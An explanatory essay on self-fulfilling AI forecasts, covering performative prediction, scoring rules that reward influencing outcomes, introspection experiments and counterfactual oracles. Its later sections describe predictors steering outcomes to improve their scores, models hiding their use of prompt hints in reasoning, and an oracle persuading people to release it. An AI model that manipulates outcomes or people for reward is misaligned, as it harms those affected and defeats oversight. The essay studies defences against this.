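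Suppose such a predictor is asked a question that depends on what the machine on the desk will say next. It can't look up the answer, because it hasn't produced the answer yet. To work it out in detail, it would have to simulate the machine, and the simulated machine would have to simulate another, without end. Maxwell expects either that the computation would run on uselessly or that the predictor would fall back on a rough description of the machine, based on the machine's track record.

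Maxwell contrasts this with a prominent stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, and the shares would then no longer be overpriced. So the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argues that this check is an additional procedure, and that a system trained only to map inputs to outcomes does not need it.

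Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough about the predictor for it to need a model of itself, a network that used the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself would be simpler than one that stored the same information twice. Maxwell answered that ordinary training data aren't about the predictor, so there is usually nothing to duplicate, and that reusing machinery doesn't make a system aware that it is the thing it is modelling. Hubinger's argument is therefore weak for a small model trained only on loan records, but stronger for one trained on a large body of recent text, which may describe similar systems at length.

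A commenter called Bunthut found a way around the need for a self-model. Suppose the predictor has learned a crude rule about the box on the desk: it always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital files are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully they look after the files, which depends on what the box tells them. Less secure files lead to more use of paper, and so to more paperclips. The rule therefore implies that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The predictor calculates that number and returns it as its best estimate, and because the predictor is the box, the number comes true. In Bunthut's words, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple," so the predictor doesn't need to simulate anything in detail.

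Maxwell awarded Bunthut his prize for the best objection, then argued that a predictor can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast if it has the ordinary belief that some system's forecasts always come true. In the loan example, suppose the predictor believes this about a credit bureau and expects the bureau to publish a number for the borrower. In its first draft of the future, the bureau publishes 0.10, but 16 per cent of such borrowers then default, so the bureau is wrong. The predictor changes the bureau's number to 0.16, which raises the default rate to 0.196, and so on until both numbers reach 0.25. If the bureau's figures come from this same predictor, it has produced a self-fulfilling forecast without representing itself.

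This depends on how the predictor forms its answer. Maxwell considered methods that revise a story until it is plausible, or that draft many stories and discard the inconsistent ones, and he conceded that revision might not reach a self-consistent story. A network that computes its answer in one pass may do neither. But a careful reasoner could reach the same number without drafts. If the evidence shows that the bureau's published number will match the default rate and that borrowers respond according to f, then 0.25 is the only value that satisfies both conditions. Any mistake is in the belief that the bureau's number will match. The bureau's record may come from years when few borrowers saw its figures, in which case it is weak evidence that they stay accurate when everyone sees them.

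### Questions that describe an answer without containing it

The question "Will this system's next answer be below one half?" contains no answer from the system, but the correct response depends on what the system answers next. The levelled language of Bengio and colleagues excludes this question, but it might still be possible to ask it in plain language. They report no result on this, and the argument below is an inference from their definitions.

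The statement "the number on the lender's website at noon on Tuesday is below 0.5" looks like an ordinary statement about the world, because it describes a web page that anyone can check. Whether it refers to the predictor's answer depends on what the lender's staff post. It doesn't if they post last month's default rate, but if they post the predictor's answer to this very question, it has the same truth value as the statement that the levels exclude. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter that inspects only the wording can't distinguish them.

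Readmitting the statement still leaves the posterior with a single value. The difficulty arises when the lender posts a number, because any number misses the correct answer by at least 0.5. If "above" replaced "below" in the statement, 0 and 1 would both be correct. But if the prior treats every posted number as equally likely, the posterior is 0.5, and posting 0.5 makes the statement false. A predictor that reasoned about its own output could choose 0 or 1 and be right, so departing from the posterior would improve its accuracy in this case.

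Stating the release in the question, as the fixed-data design does, helps here too. The statement is true if the lender sets the website's number to 0.3 and false if the lender sets it to 0.7. The scaffold can then determine that no number is correct for the original question and publish nothing. But whoever writes the question has to know that "the number on the lender's website" will be the predictor's own output. This is easy to check for a single website. It is much harder for "the average default rate that lenders in the region will announce next month", because some of those announcements may come from a copy of the predictor that another firm uses. Plain language therefore allows the self-reference that the levels exclude, and protection against it depends on someone recognising which descriptions refer to a release.

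### What language models can predict about their own outputs

These arguments matter more in practice if models can predict their own outputs. Experiments show that they can to a limited extent, though researchers disagree about where the ability comes from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work by Laine and colleagues, who asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts and found that several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well. The stronger results described earlier, which critics attribute to resemblance, came from models trained specifically for self-prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that, because those models needed special training, it remains unclear whether the ability appears without it.

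One experiment avoids some of these difficulties by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how experimenters trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights on different attributes, as a buyer might care three times as much about a flat's location as about its size. They then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, accounting for about a quarter to three-tenths of the variation. Reports from models without the training showed almost no correlation, at 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models had therefore not guessed from common sense, and they couldn't have inferred their preferences from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. But training may also have stored a description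 of the preferences, in which case the models recalled it without observing how they decide.

Most tests have found no evidence that a model knows more about itself than an observer could. One of them concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. An earlier study had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with the judgments of outside observers, using sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or lower and of 1.5 or higher. In one condition, a model wrote a sentence and reflected on its own temperature. In the others, the same model or a different one inferred the temperature from only the prompt and the finished sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), self-reflection was no more accurate.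 When the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a model generally reported a low temperature, which suggests that it was judging by the wording of the request.

A test of grammar had a similar result. Experimenters asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's replies tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models, and describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed overall.

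Privileged access matters less for self-fulfilling forecasts than this debate might suggest. The lender's predictor doesn't need to observe its own workings to predict the number the lender will publish. If another model could infer the number from the question and the predictor's past answers, the predictor may be able to infer it the same way. Resemblance would also let it predict the number, so the risk remains even if the critics' explanation of self-prediction is correct.

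However, none of these experiments lets a model's answer change the outcome it is predicting. A model could predict its own replies perfectly and still ignore their effect on borrowers. To test for self-fulfilling forecasts, an experimenter would have to train a model on records in which nothing was published, tell it that its answer will be public, and see whether it returns 0.10, 0.25 or something else. The model's written reasoning might not show why it chose that number. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which experimenters planted hints about the right answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, so a model might also account for its own influence without mentioning it. Results for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 are also weak evidence of what current models can do.

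### What training would correct

Bengio and colleagues reply that if reasoning about its own output moves their predictor away from the posterior, it has made the kind of error that training is meant to remove. Suppose the correct answer for an old loan, on which the lender published nothing, is 0.10, but the predictor returns 0.25. Its expected squared error is 0.1125 instead of 0.09, so training pushes its answer back toward 0.10. On this view, a model may be able to reason about its own forecasts, provided that its answers stay close to the posterior.

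The reply is strongest against a model that picks one self-consistent prediction over another because it prefers the outcome, and weaker against a forecast that follows from a reasonable belief. If the records support the claim that the bureau's figures come true, the posterior for the borrower is 0.25, and training has nothing to correct. Treating the release as an intervention helps, because if the bureau's number is set to 0.10 from outside, the answer is 0.16 whatever the bureau's reputation.

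The reply also depends on training that includes questions on which the error would show. Suppose a predictor ignores the number stated in the question and always returns the self-consistent 0.25. When the question states that the lender publishes 0.10, this answer is too high by 0.09, which adds 0.0081 to the expected squared error. If one training question in 10,000 has this form, the average loss rises by less than a millionth, so training does little to correct the error. Raising the share to one in ten makes that increase a thousand times larger. Bengio and colleagues would guarantee questions about harm a share of training, and the same guarantee could be extended to questions of this form.

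Even a large share would catch only the errors that appear on those questions. A predictor might answer correctly whenever the question includes what the lender publishes, and solve for a self-consistent number whenever it doesn't. The lender can avoid this by always including its own release. But the answer to a question about next year's default rate across the region also depends on what other lenders' predictors will publish, which the lender doesn't know and so can't include. Correcting the predictor on such questions requires training on questions that omit other systems' forecasts, along with a defensible prior over those forecasts.

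## The case for predictions that stay correct after deployment

A bank builds a loan-default model to act on its estimates. Researchers in performative prediction therefore treat feedback as normal for a deployed model and judge the model on the data its deployment produces.

Engineers usually encounter this feedback as distribution shift, a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, and respond by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues went through a published list of applications in which such shifts occur and marked those where the model could be a cause. For example, fraudsters adapt to fraud detectors, and police patrols deter crime in the places where a model predicts it. Some institutions want their predictions to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes American school districts that predict which students will fail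 to graduate so that they can help those students.

### The distribution map, stability and optimality

The theory's central device is the distribution map D, which assigns to each setting θ of a model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) the distribution D(θ) of records that appears once someone deploys that model. In causal terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the deployed model to θ. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, so it leaves out lasting effects such as the damage an old default does to a borrower's finances.

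In the loan example, the model is a single number p, and D(p) is a distribution in which default has probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss ℓ on the records Z that it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model satisfies a different condition:

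$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Here the distribution stays fixed at whatever θ_PS produces, and no other model may fit those records better. If the lender publishes 0.25, a quarter of borrowers default and 0.25 best fits their records, so the model is stable. Publishing 0 is optimal because it gives the lowest squared error once its effect on defaults is counted. It is not stable, because a tenth of borrowers then default and anyone who refits the model will replace 0 with 0.10.

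A stable model can still be wrong for individual borrowers. Suppose the lender can publish only one number, p, for everybody. Half the borrowers default with probability 0.1 + 0.6p and the other half with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. The average rate is 0.2 + 0.6p, so the stable number is 0.50. At that number, the two groups default at rates of 0.40 and 0.60, so the prediction is wrong for both, even though no single number would fit the resulting records better.

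The lender can easily check stability by collecting records under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the fitted model changes. Optimality is much harder to check because current records generally don't show what would happen under a model the lender has never deployed.

### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest form of retraining, in which each new model is the exact best fit to the records the previous one produced. They prove that this process converges to a unique stable model under three conditions.

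- **Limited sensitivity.** If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one into the other. For two coins it is the difference between their probabilities, so in the loan example ε = 0.6.
- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes by at most β when a record changes by one unit. Squared error (y − p)² has slope 2(p − y), so β = 2. (The original theorem also limits how fast the slope changes with the parameters, and for squared error that limit is 2 as well.)
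- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upward everywhere by at least γ, so there is always one clear best fit. The second derivative of squared error is 2, so γ = 2.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart. By the first condition, their records differ by at most εd. By the second, replacing one set of records with the other changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd at any point. By the third, cancelling a slope of that size moves the best fit by at most βεd/γ. Retraining both models therefore leaves them no more than (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so there can be only one stable model, and after k rounds

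$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

For the loan, εβ/γ = 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6. The observed default rate fits the records best, so at each retraining the lender publishes the default rate observed in the previous round. If the lender first publishes 0, the published rates are as follows.

| Round | Published number | Resulting default rate | Distance of published number from 0.25 |
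|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.2176 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.2176 | 0.2306 | 0.0324 |
| 5 | 0.2306 | 0.2383 | 0.0194 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 0.25 by exactly 0.6, so the theorem's bound is the actual rate here. After seven rounds, the published number is within 0.01 of 0.25. A lender who starts by publishing 1 approaches 0.25 from above, through 0.70, 0.52 and 0.412.

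Each round is ordinary training on a fixed dataset and does not reward the model for the effects of its release. The lender still ends up with a self-consistent prediction, because each dataset records the effects of the previous release.

### What fails without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. For strong convexity, they use the loss βyθ, which is a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that equals εθ for the deployed θ. If the deployed model is 1, the outcome is positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the best fit is 1 again. However small ε is, retraining keeps alternating between the two and never reaches the stable model at 0. A straight-line loss puts the best fit at one end of the range, so even a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end.

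Their counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink, where the slope jumps. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

When the data are too sensitive to the model, retraining amplifies differences. Suppose that each ten points of published risk add twelve points of real risk, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 1.2p up to a maximum of 1. Starting from 0, the lender publishes 0.10, 0.22, 0.364, 0.537, 0.744, 0.993 and then 1. The sequence stops there only because a probability can't exceed 1. In the paper's version the outcome has no upper limit, and the numbers grow forever.

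These cases show that the theorem needs all three conditions, but retraining can still converge when one of them fails. This matters for neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures sensitivity to changes in the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which lets them drop the requirement that the loss be convex in the parameters.

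A real lender also sees a limited number of borrowers, so its default rates are noisy. With 1,000 borrowers per round, the published number in the loan example would keep fluctuating around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.017. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining can still converge with as little as one new record per release if the updates get steadily smaller. They also found that releasing after every update works well when feedback is weak, while collecting more records between releases converges faster when feedback is strong.

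### A simulation with strategic loan applicants

To illustrate the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from a public dataset. They used data on 18,357 people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each person, such as age and monthly income. The lender fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants could alter three of their features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans.

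Each simulated applicant changed these features to lower their predicted risk, stopping when the burden of further change outweighed the benefit. This amounts to subtracting ε times the model's weights from the three features, so a larger ε means that the features are easier to change. The changes made the model's inputs less informative without affecting whether the applicant would default. In the loan example, by contrast, publishing a number changes the risk itself.

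Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was small enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation because it takes only one gradient step between releases. This method also converged when ε was small, although its guarantee covered none of the tested values. The conditions for guaranteed convergence are therefore stricter than necessary, at least for this simulator. In a reduced version with two features, retraining ended close to the optimal model for a small ε and oscillated for a large one.

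The simulation shows how retraining behaves if all applicants know the model and respond to it by the same formula, but it can't show that real applicants do. This assumption affects the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in the standard model of rational applicants, stable models can cease to exist as soon as some applicants don't respond strategically.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* draws a practical distinction between the two kinds of feedback. A bank might account for the effect of interest rates by including the rate in the question, much as the fixed-data design includes the published number. Applicants who change their payment habits because a model exists are harder to deal with, since they undermine the correlations the model learned.

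### What retraining converges to

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes that small changes in a model have limited effects on the data. Two recent papers rely somewhat less on assumptions about the world and more on the designer's choices. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) proposes a method for nonlinear models that converges to a stable model at a steady rate if the user sets one of its parameters appropriately. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers feedback of any strength and asks what determines the end point of retraining.

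Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a person with features x is s(x) + b·h(x), where h(x) is the deployed prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model. Retraining under squared error then repeats the update h → s + bh. If b is between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to

$$h_{PS}(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1 - b}.$$

In the loan example, s = 0.10 and b = 0.6, so retraining leads to a published risk of 0.10/0.4 = 0.25, which is 2.5 times the borrower's underlying risk. A borrower with an underlying risk of 0.04 would end up at 0.10, and one with 0.16 at 0.40. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking given by the stable signal but not its absolute values.

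This conclusion depends on feedback being equally strong for everyone. Hardt also analyses feedback that varies from person to person, which can change the ranking. Suppose one borrower has an underlying risk of 0.10 and a feedback strength of 0.6, while another has 0.15 and 0.2. Retraining raises the first borrower's published risk to 0.25 and the second's to about 0.19. The borrower with the lower underlying risk now has the higher published risk and actually defaults more often.

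If the feedback is stronger than 1, Hardt stabilises retraining with regularisation, an added penalty on large predictions. With f(p) = 0.1 + 1.2p again, adding the penalty p² to the squared error changes the update to p → 0.05 + 0.6p, which converges to 0.125. But when the lender publishes 0.125, the default rate is 0.25, twice the prediction. The prediction could still rank borrowers if the feedback were equally strong for all of them, but it is useless as a probability. Hardt's formula for recovering the stable point of the original problem gives −0.5 here, because no probability below the maximum of 1 satisfies p = 0.1 + 1.2p.

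When the feedback is moderate, a lender can calculate the stable point without waiting for convergence. The first three numbers in the loan sequence are 0, 0.10 and 0.16. The second step is 0.6 times the first, so the feedback b is 0.6 and the stable point is 0.10/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. This shortcut fails if the economy changes between retrainings. Suppose a recession raises the underlying risk from 0.10 to 0.13 between the first and second retraining. The third number becomes 0.19, the estimated feedback becomes 0.9, and the formula gives a stable point of 1, which would mean that everyone defaults. The true stable point is 0.13/(1 − 0.6) = 0.325.

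Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text written by earlier versions. If 90 per cent of each new training set is model-written and the rest is fresh human text, the difference between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 12 per cent remains after 20 rounds. The model converges to the human distribution, with no amplification, because the human text doesn't respond to the model. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so it excludes the sampling and fitting errors that might build up in practice.

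### Accurate about a bad state

The main objection to aiming for stability is that a stable model can accurately predict a bad outcome that it helped to cause. When the lender publishes a prediction of 0.25, about 250 of every 1,000 borrowers default. If it had published nothing, about 100 would have. The lender's records show that a quarter of borrowers default, but not that the prediction caused about 150 of those defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

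A stable model can also be bad by the standard of predictive loss alone. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. For a model θ, the outcome is always z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Suppose β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.6, which is as strong a feedback as in the loan example. Retraining then meets all the conditions of the theorem and converges to 0, because the best fit to the current data is 0.6 times the current model. But the performative risk is −0.1θ², which is highest at 0 and falls as θ moves away in either direction.

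Perdomo and colleagues had already offered a partial answer, a bound on how far apart stable and optimal models can be:

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the records that the stable model produces, the optimal model fits worse by at least (γ/2)d², because of strong convexity. It can make up for this only by changing the records, and that lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. For it to come out ahead, d can't exceed 2L_zε/γ.

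The bound is helpful when feedback is weak. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.05p, it puts the two within 0.05 of each other, and they are about 0.02 apart, at 0.105 and 0.083. For the original loan, the bound is 0.6, while the actual distance is 0.25. A bound of 0.6 rules out very little, since the published number must lie between 0 and 1 anyway. In the example constructed by Miller and colleagues, the bound rules out nothing, because it is larger than the distance from 0 to the edge of the permitted range.

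### Optimising performative risk directly

Miller and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the optimal model itself. This is easiest when performative risk is convex, because small improvements then lead to the best model. They prove that it is convex when ε ≤ γ/(2β), given a further condition on the distribution map that the loan example meets. This limit is half the one for retraining. In the loan example, the sensitivity of 0.6 is above the convexity limit of 0.5, and the performative risk, 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², curves downward. Retraining is still certain to converge because 0.6 is below its limit of 1, but a search by small improvements has no general guarantee of finding the optimum. For some families of distribution maps, such as those where the model adds a linear shift to a numerical outcome, performative risk can be convex however strong the feedback is.

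One way to search is to deploy slightly different models and compare their losses. Miller and colleagues propose a method that needs less data. It first estimates the distribution map, then chooses the model that would do best if the estimate were correct. Its success depends on the estimate, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite results showing that when data are scarce, even a somewhat wrong model of the response can beat a method that assumes no particular form for the response, provided the error is not too large.

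A third method, from Jagadeesan and colleagues, explores cautiously. Each deployment reveals a whole distribution of outcomes, so the lender can calculate how any other number would have scored on the same borrowers, then allow for the most those borrowers could change. Suppose publishing 0.25 gives an expected squared error of 0.1875. On the same records, 0.90 would have scored 0.61. Moving from 0.25 to 0.90 could lower that error by at most 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, so publishing 0.90 would score at least 0.22. That is worse than 0.1875, so the lender can rule out 0.90 without trying it on anyone.

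All these methods look for a model that does well partly because of how it changes people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and separate it from learning by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ, where φ is the model currently deployed:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\big].$$

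The first term measures how well the new model fits current conditions, and the bracket measures what it gains by changing them. Suppose the lender changes its forecast from 0.25 to 0. On current borrowers, the new forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25, which is worse than the present 0.1875. Publishing it then lowers the default rate, which reduces the error by 0.15, to 0.10. The whole improvement comes from the forecast's effect on borrowers. Bengio and colleagues designed their training requirements to exclude this kind of reward.

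How much a firm can gain by steering depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence as "performative power", the largest average change the firm could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits the gain from steering, and a firm without it can gain only by learning. In a simple economic model with only two firms offering identical services, neither has performative power, because users can switch. This is less reassuring if both firms use copies of the same predictor, because changing the predictor would then change what both publish.

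In the loan example, steering helps borrowers because fewer defaults also make defaults easier to predict. With stronger feedback, steering can harm them. Suppose the default rate is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.9p when the lender publishes p. If the lender publishes 0, one borrower in ten defaults and the expected squared error is 0.10. If it publishes 1, every borrower defaults and the error is zero. Publishing 1 is therefore performatively optimal. It is also the only stable choice, so retraining leads there as well, even though 900 of every 1,000 borrowers would repay if the lender published nothing.

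## The case for scoring that leaves a predictor nothing to gain from its influence

A lender whose forecast of 1 makes every borrower default gets a perfect score under squared error, because the score depends only on how close the forecast was to the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study what a forecaster would report if it cared only about its expected score, and whether a better scoring rule would make its report honest, by which they mean self-consistent.

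A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the true probability is q, reporting q has a better expected score than any other report. Squared error has this property. If a borrower defaults with probability q and the lender reports p, the expected penalty is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the penalty that even an honest forecaster receives because the outcome is uncertain. It is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. If the report can't affect the borrower, the second term is constant, so the forecaster can reduce only the first. But if q = f(p), the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the borrower easier to predict.

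For the loan, the two terms add up to 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p².

| Published number | True default rate | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Reporting 0 instead of 0.25 costs the forecaster 0.01 in accuracy but saves 0.0975 because the borrower becomes more predictable.

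Other proper rules have the same fault to different degrees. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Reporting 0 would risk an infinite penalty. The report with the lowest expected penalty for the loan is about 0.047, which leads to a true default rate of about 0.128.

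### Why honesty is rarely the best report

Every strictly proper score can take the form

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q-p),$$

where G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q, and g is the slope of G. The function G must be strictly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere. Honest forecasters therefore score better at one or both extremes than in the middle, and a forecaster with influence has a reason to move the outcome towards an extreme.

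Substituting f(p) for q and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a best report between 0 and 1:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}.$$

The left side is the gap between the report and the truth. It can be zero only if a small change in the report would not affect the outcome, or if the report is at G's lowest point, which is p = 0.5 for squared error. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent.

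They also show that the problem remains even when exactly one report is self-consistent. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Because G is convex, for any forecast p\* between 0 and 1, some other forecast scores better. They then pull the response slightly towards p\*, so that only p\* remains self-consistent. The other forecast is now slightly inaccurate, but it still scores better if the pull is weak enough. For example, let p\* = 0.5 and f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The honest report of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. A report of 1 makes the true probability 0.95 and has an expected squared error of 0.05.

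### How far the best report can stray

If f never changes by more than L times the change in the report, the best report under squared error is inaccurate by at most L/2. If L is also below 1, the best report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-consistent one. For the loan, L = 0.6, so the limits are 0.30 and 0.75, and the actual figures are 0.10 and 0.25.

A tighter limit on inaccuracy is L times the distance between the best-scoring report and 0.5. With weaker feedback, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, the honest report is again 0.25, but the best-scoring report is about 0.167, which leads to a default rate of about 0.233. The gap between that report and the default rate, about 0.067, equals the limit exactly.

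A forecast can be nearly accurate and still strongly influence the outcome. In a supplement to their paper, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which the true probability rises almost as fast as the report until both reach 0.8, then stays at 0.8. The only self-consistent report is 0.8, and its expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 0, the true probability and the expected squared error both drop to 0.024. That report is off by less than three percentage points, but it makes the true probability almost 80 points lower than a report of 0.8 would. Checking forecasts against outcomes would therefore not reveal this kind of manipulation.

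Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with linear response functions to see how large the errors might be in practice. With two outcomes, the largest errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the largest inaccuracy shrank, because the response was closer to one that makes every forecast come true.

They then generated 1,000 random response functions with five outcomes and found the best report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. They measured inaccuracy as the square root of the summed squared differences between reported and true probabilities. Inaccuracy averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. For example, overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an inaccuracy of about 0.1. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent one.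 Errors tended to be larger when the influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31, and the position of the self-consistent report mattered more. Sizeable errors are therefore common in the model, but the response functions were invented, so the results don't establish how common such errors are in real forecasts.

If there are only two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. With g(p) = e^{Kp}, the ratio g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the inaccuracy is at most L/K. If K = 60, the best report for the loan is 0.275, which leads to a default rate of 0.265. However, the penalty for a given small error then varies greatly with the true probability. It is about 22,000 times as large at a true probability of two-thirds as at one-half, so a model trained with this rule might be much less accurate at one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that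 every rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all response functions with a given L.

### Holding the outcome fixed during training

A developer can also keep the existing scoring rule and change how training uses it. A stop-gradient, which treats f(p) as a constant while training adjusts p, removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable but keeps the penalty for inaccuracy. Training can then settle only on a self-consistent prediction, which for the loan is 0.25.

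Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient descent of this kind converges under suitable conditions. If several predictions are self-consistent, the one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which has the best score. They suggest that such a model could be safer because it would not be choosing among predictions to serve a goal.

Prediction markets can have a similar effect, since a trader with little influence on the market's forecast has little to gain from distorting it. Suppose the lender publishes the average of 100 traders' reports and pays each trader according to the squared error of their own report. A trader who changes a report by ten points moves the default rate by only 0.06 points. The only shared report that no trader would gain by changing is about 0.246, which leads to a default rate of about 0.248. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally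 that a market's prediction is close to self-consistent if every trader has a small weight.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* removes the reward for influence from the score by estimating the difference between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. For example, if two similar borrowers see the same forecast p, each then defaults with probability f(p). If their outcomes y₁ and y₂ (1 for default, 0 for repayment) are independent, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − f(p))², which penalizes only inaccuracy. This penalty is 0 for a report of 0.25 and 0.01 for a report of 0, so the forecaster no longer gains by reporting 0. The method needs more than one outcome for each forecast, which is feasible for loans but not for an election.

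Both methods make self-consistent predictions the best ones, including those that make matters worse, such as the loan's 0.25.

A stop-gradient also blocks only one way a model could come to exploit its influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) lists four others that remain even if no gradient passes through the effects of the model's predictions. The model might have learned to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might favour the models that score best in use. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly to situations in which it has influence. And developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient training.

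### Counterfactual oracles

A developer can also avoid the self-consistent answer by scoring the predictor only when nobody reads its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle. They pessimistically assume that it is extremely capable, that it acts only to gain reward, and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it from confinement.

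After the oracle produces an answer, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, they never see it. An automated system stores the answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

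where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is scored only when its message is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by writing a manipulative one. Its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, which nothing it writes can change. In the loan example, the oracle is scored only when the lender publishes nothing. The default rate is then 0.10, so that is the best answer.

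*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where the answer goes unread, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes erasing answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Operators would not have to discard any real answers, but the oracle's accuracy would depend on how well that model represents what happens when an answer goes unread.

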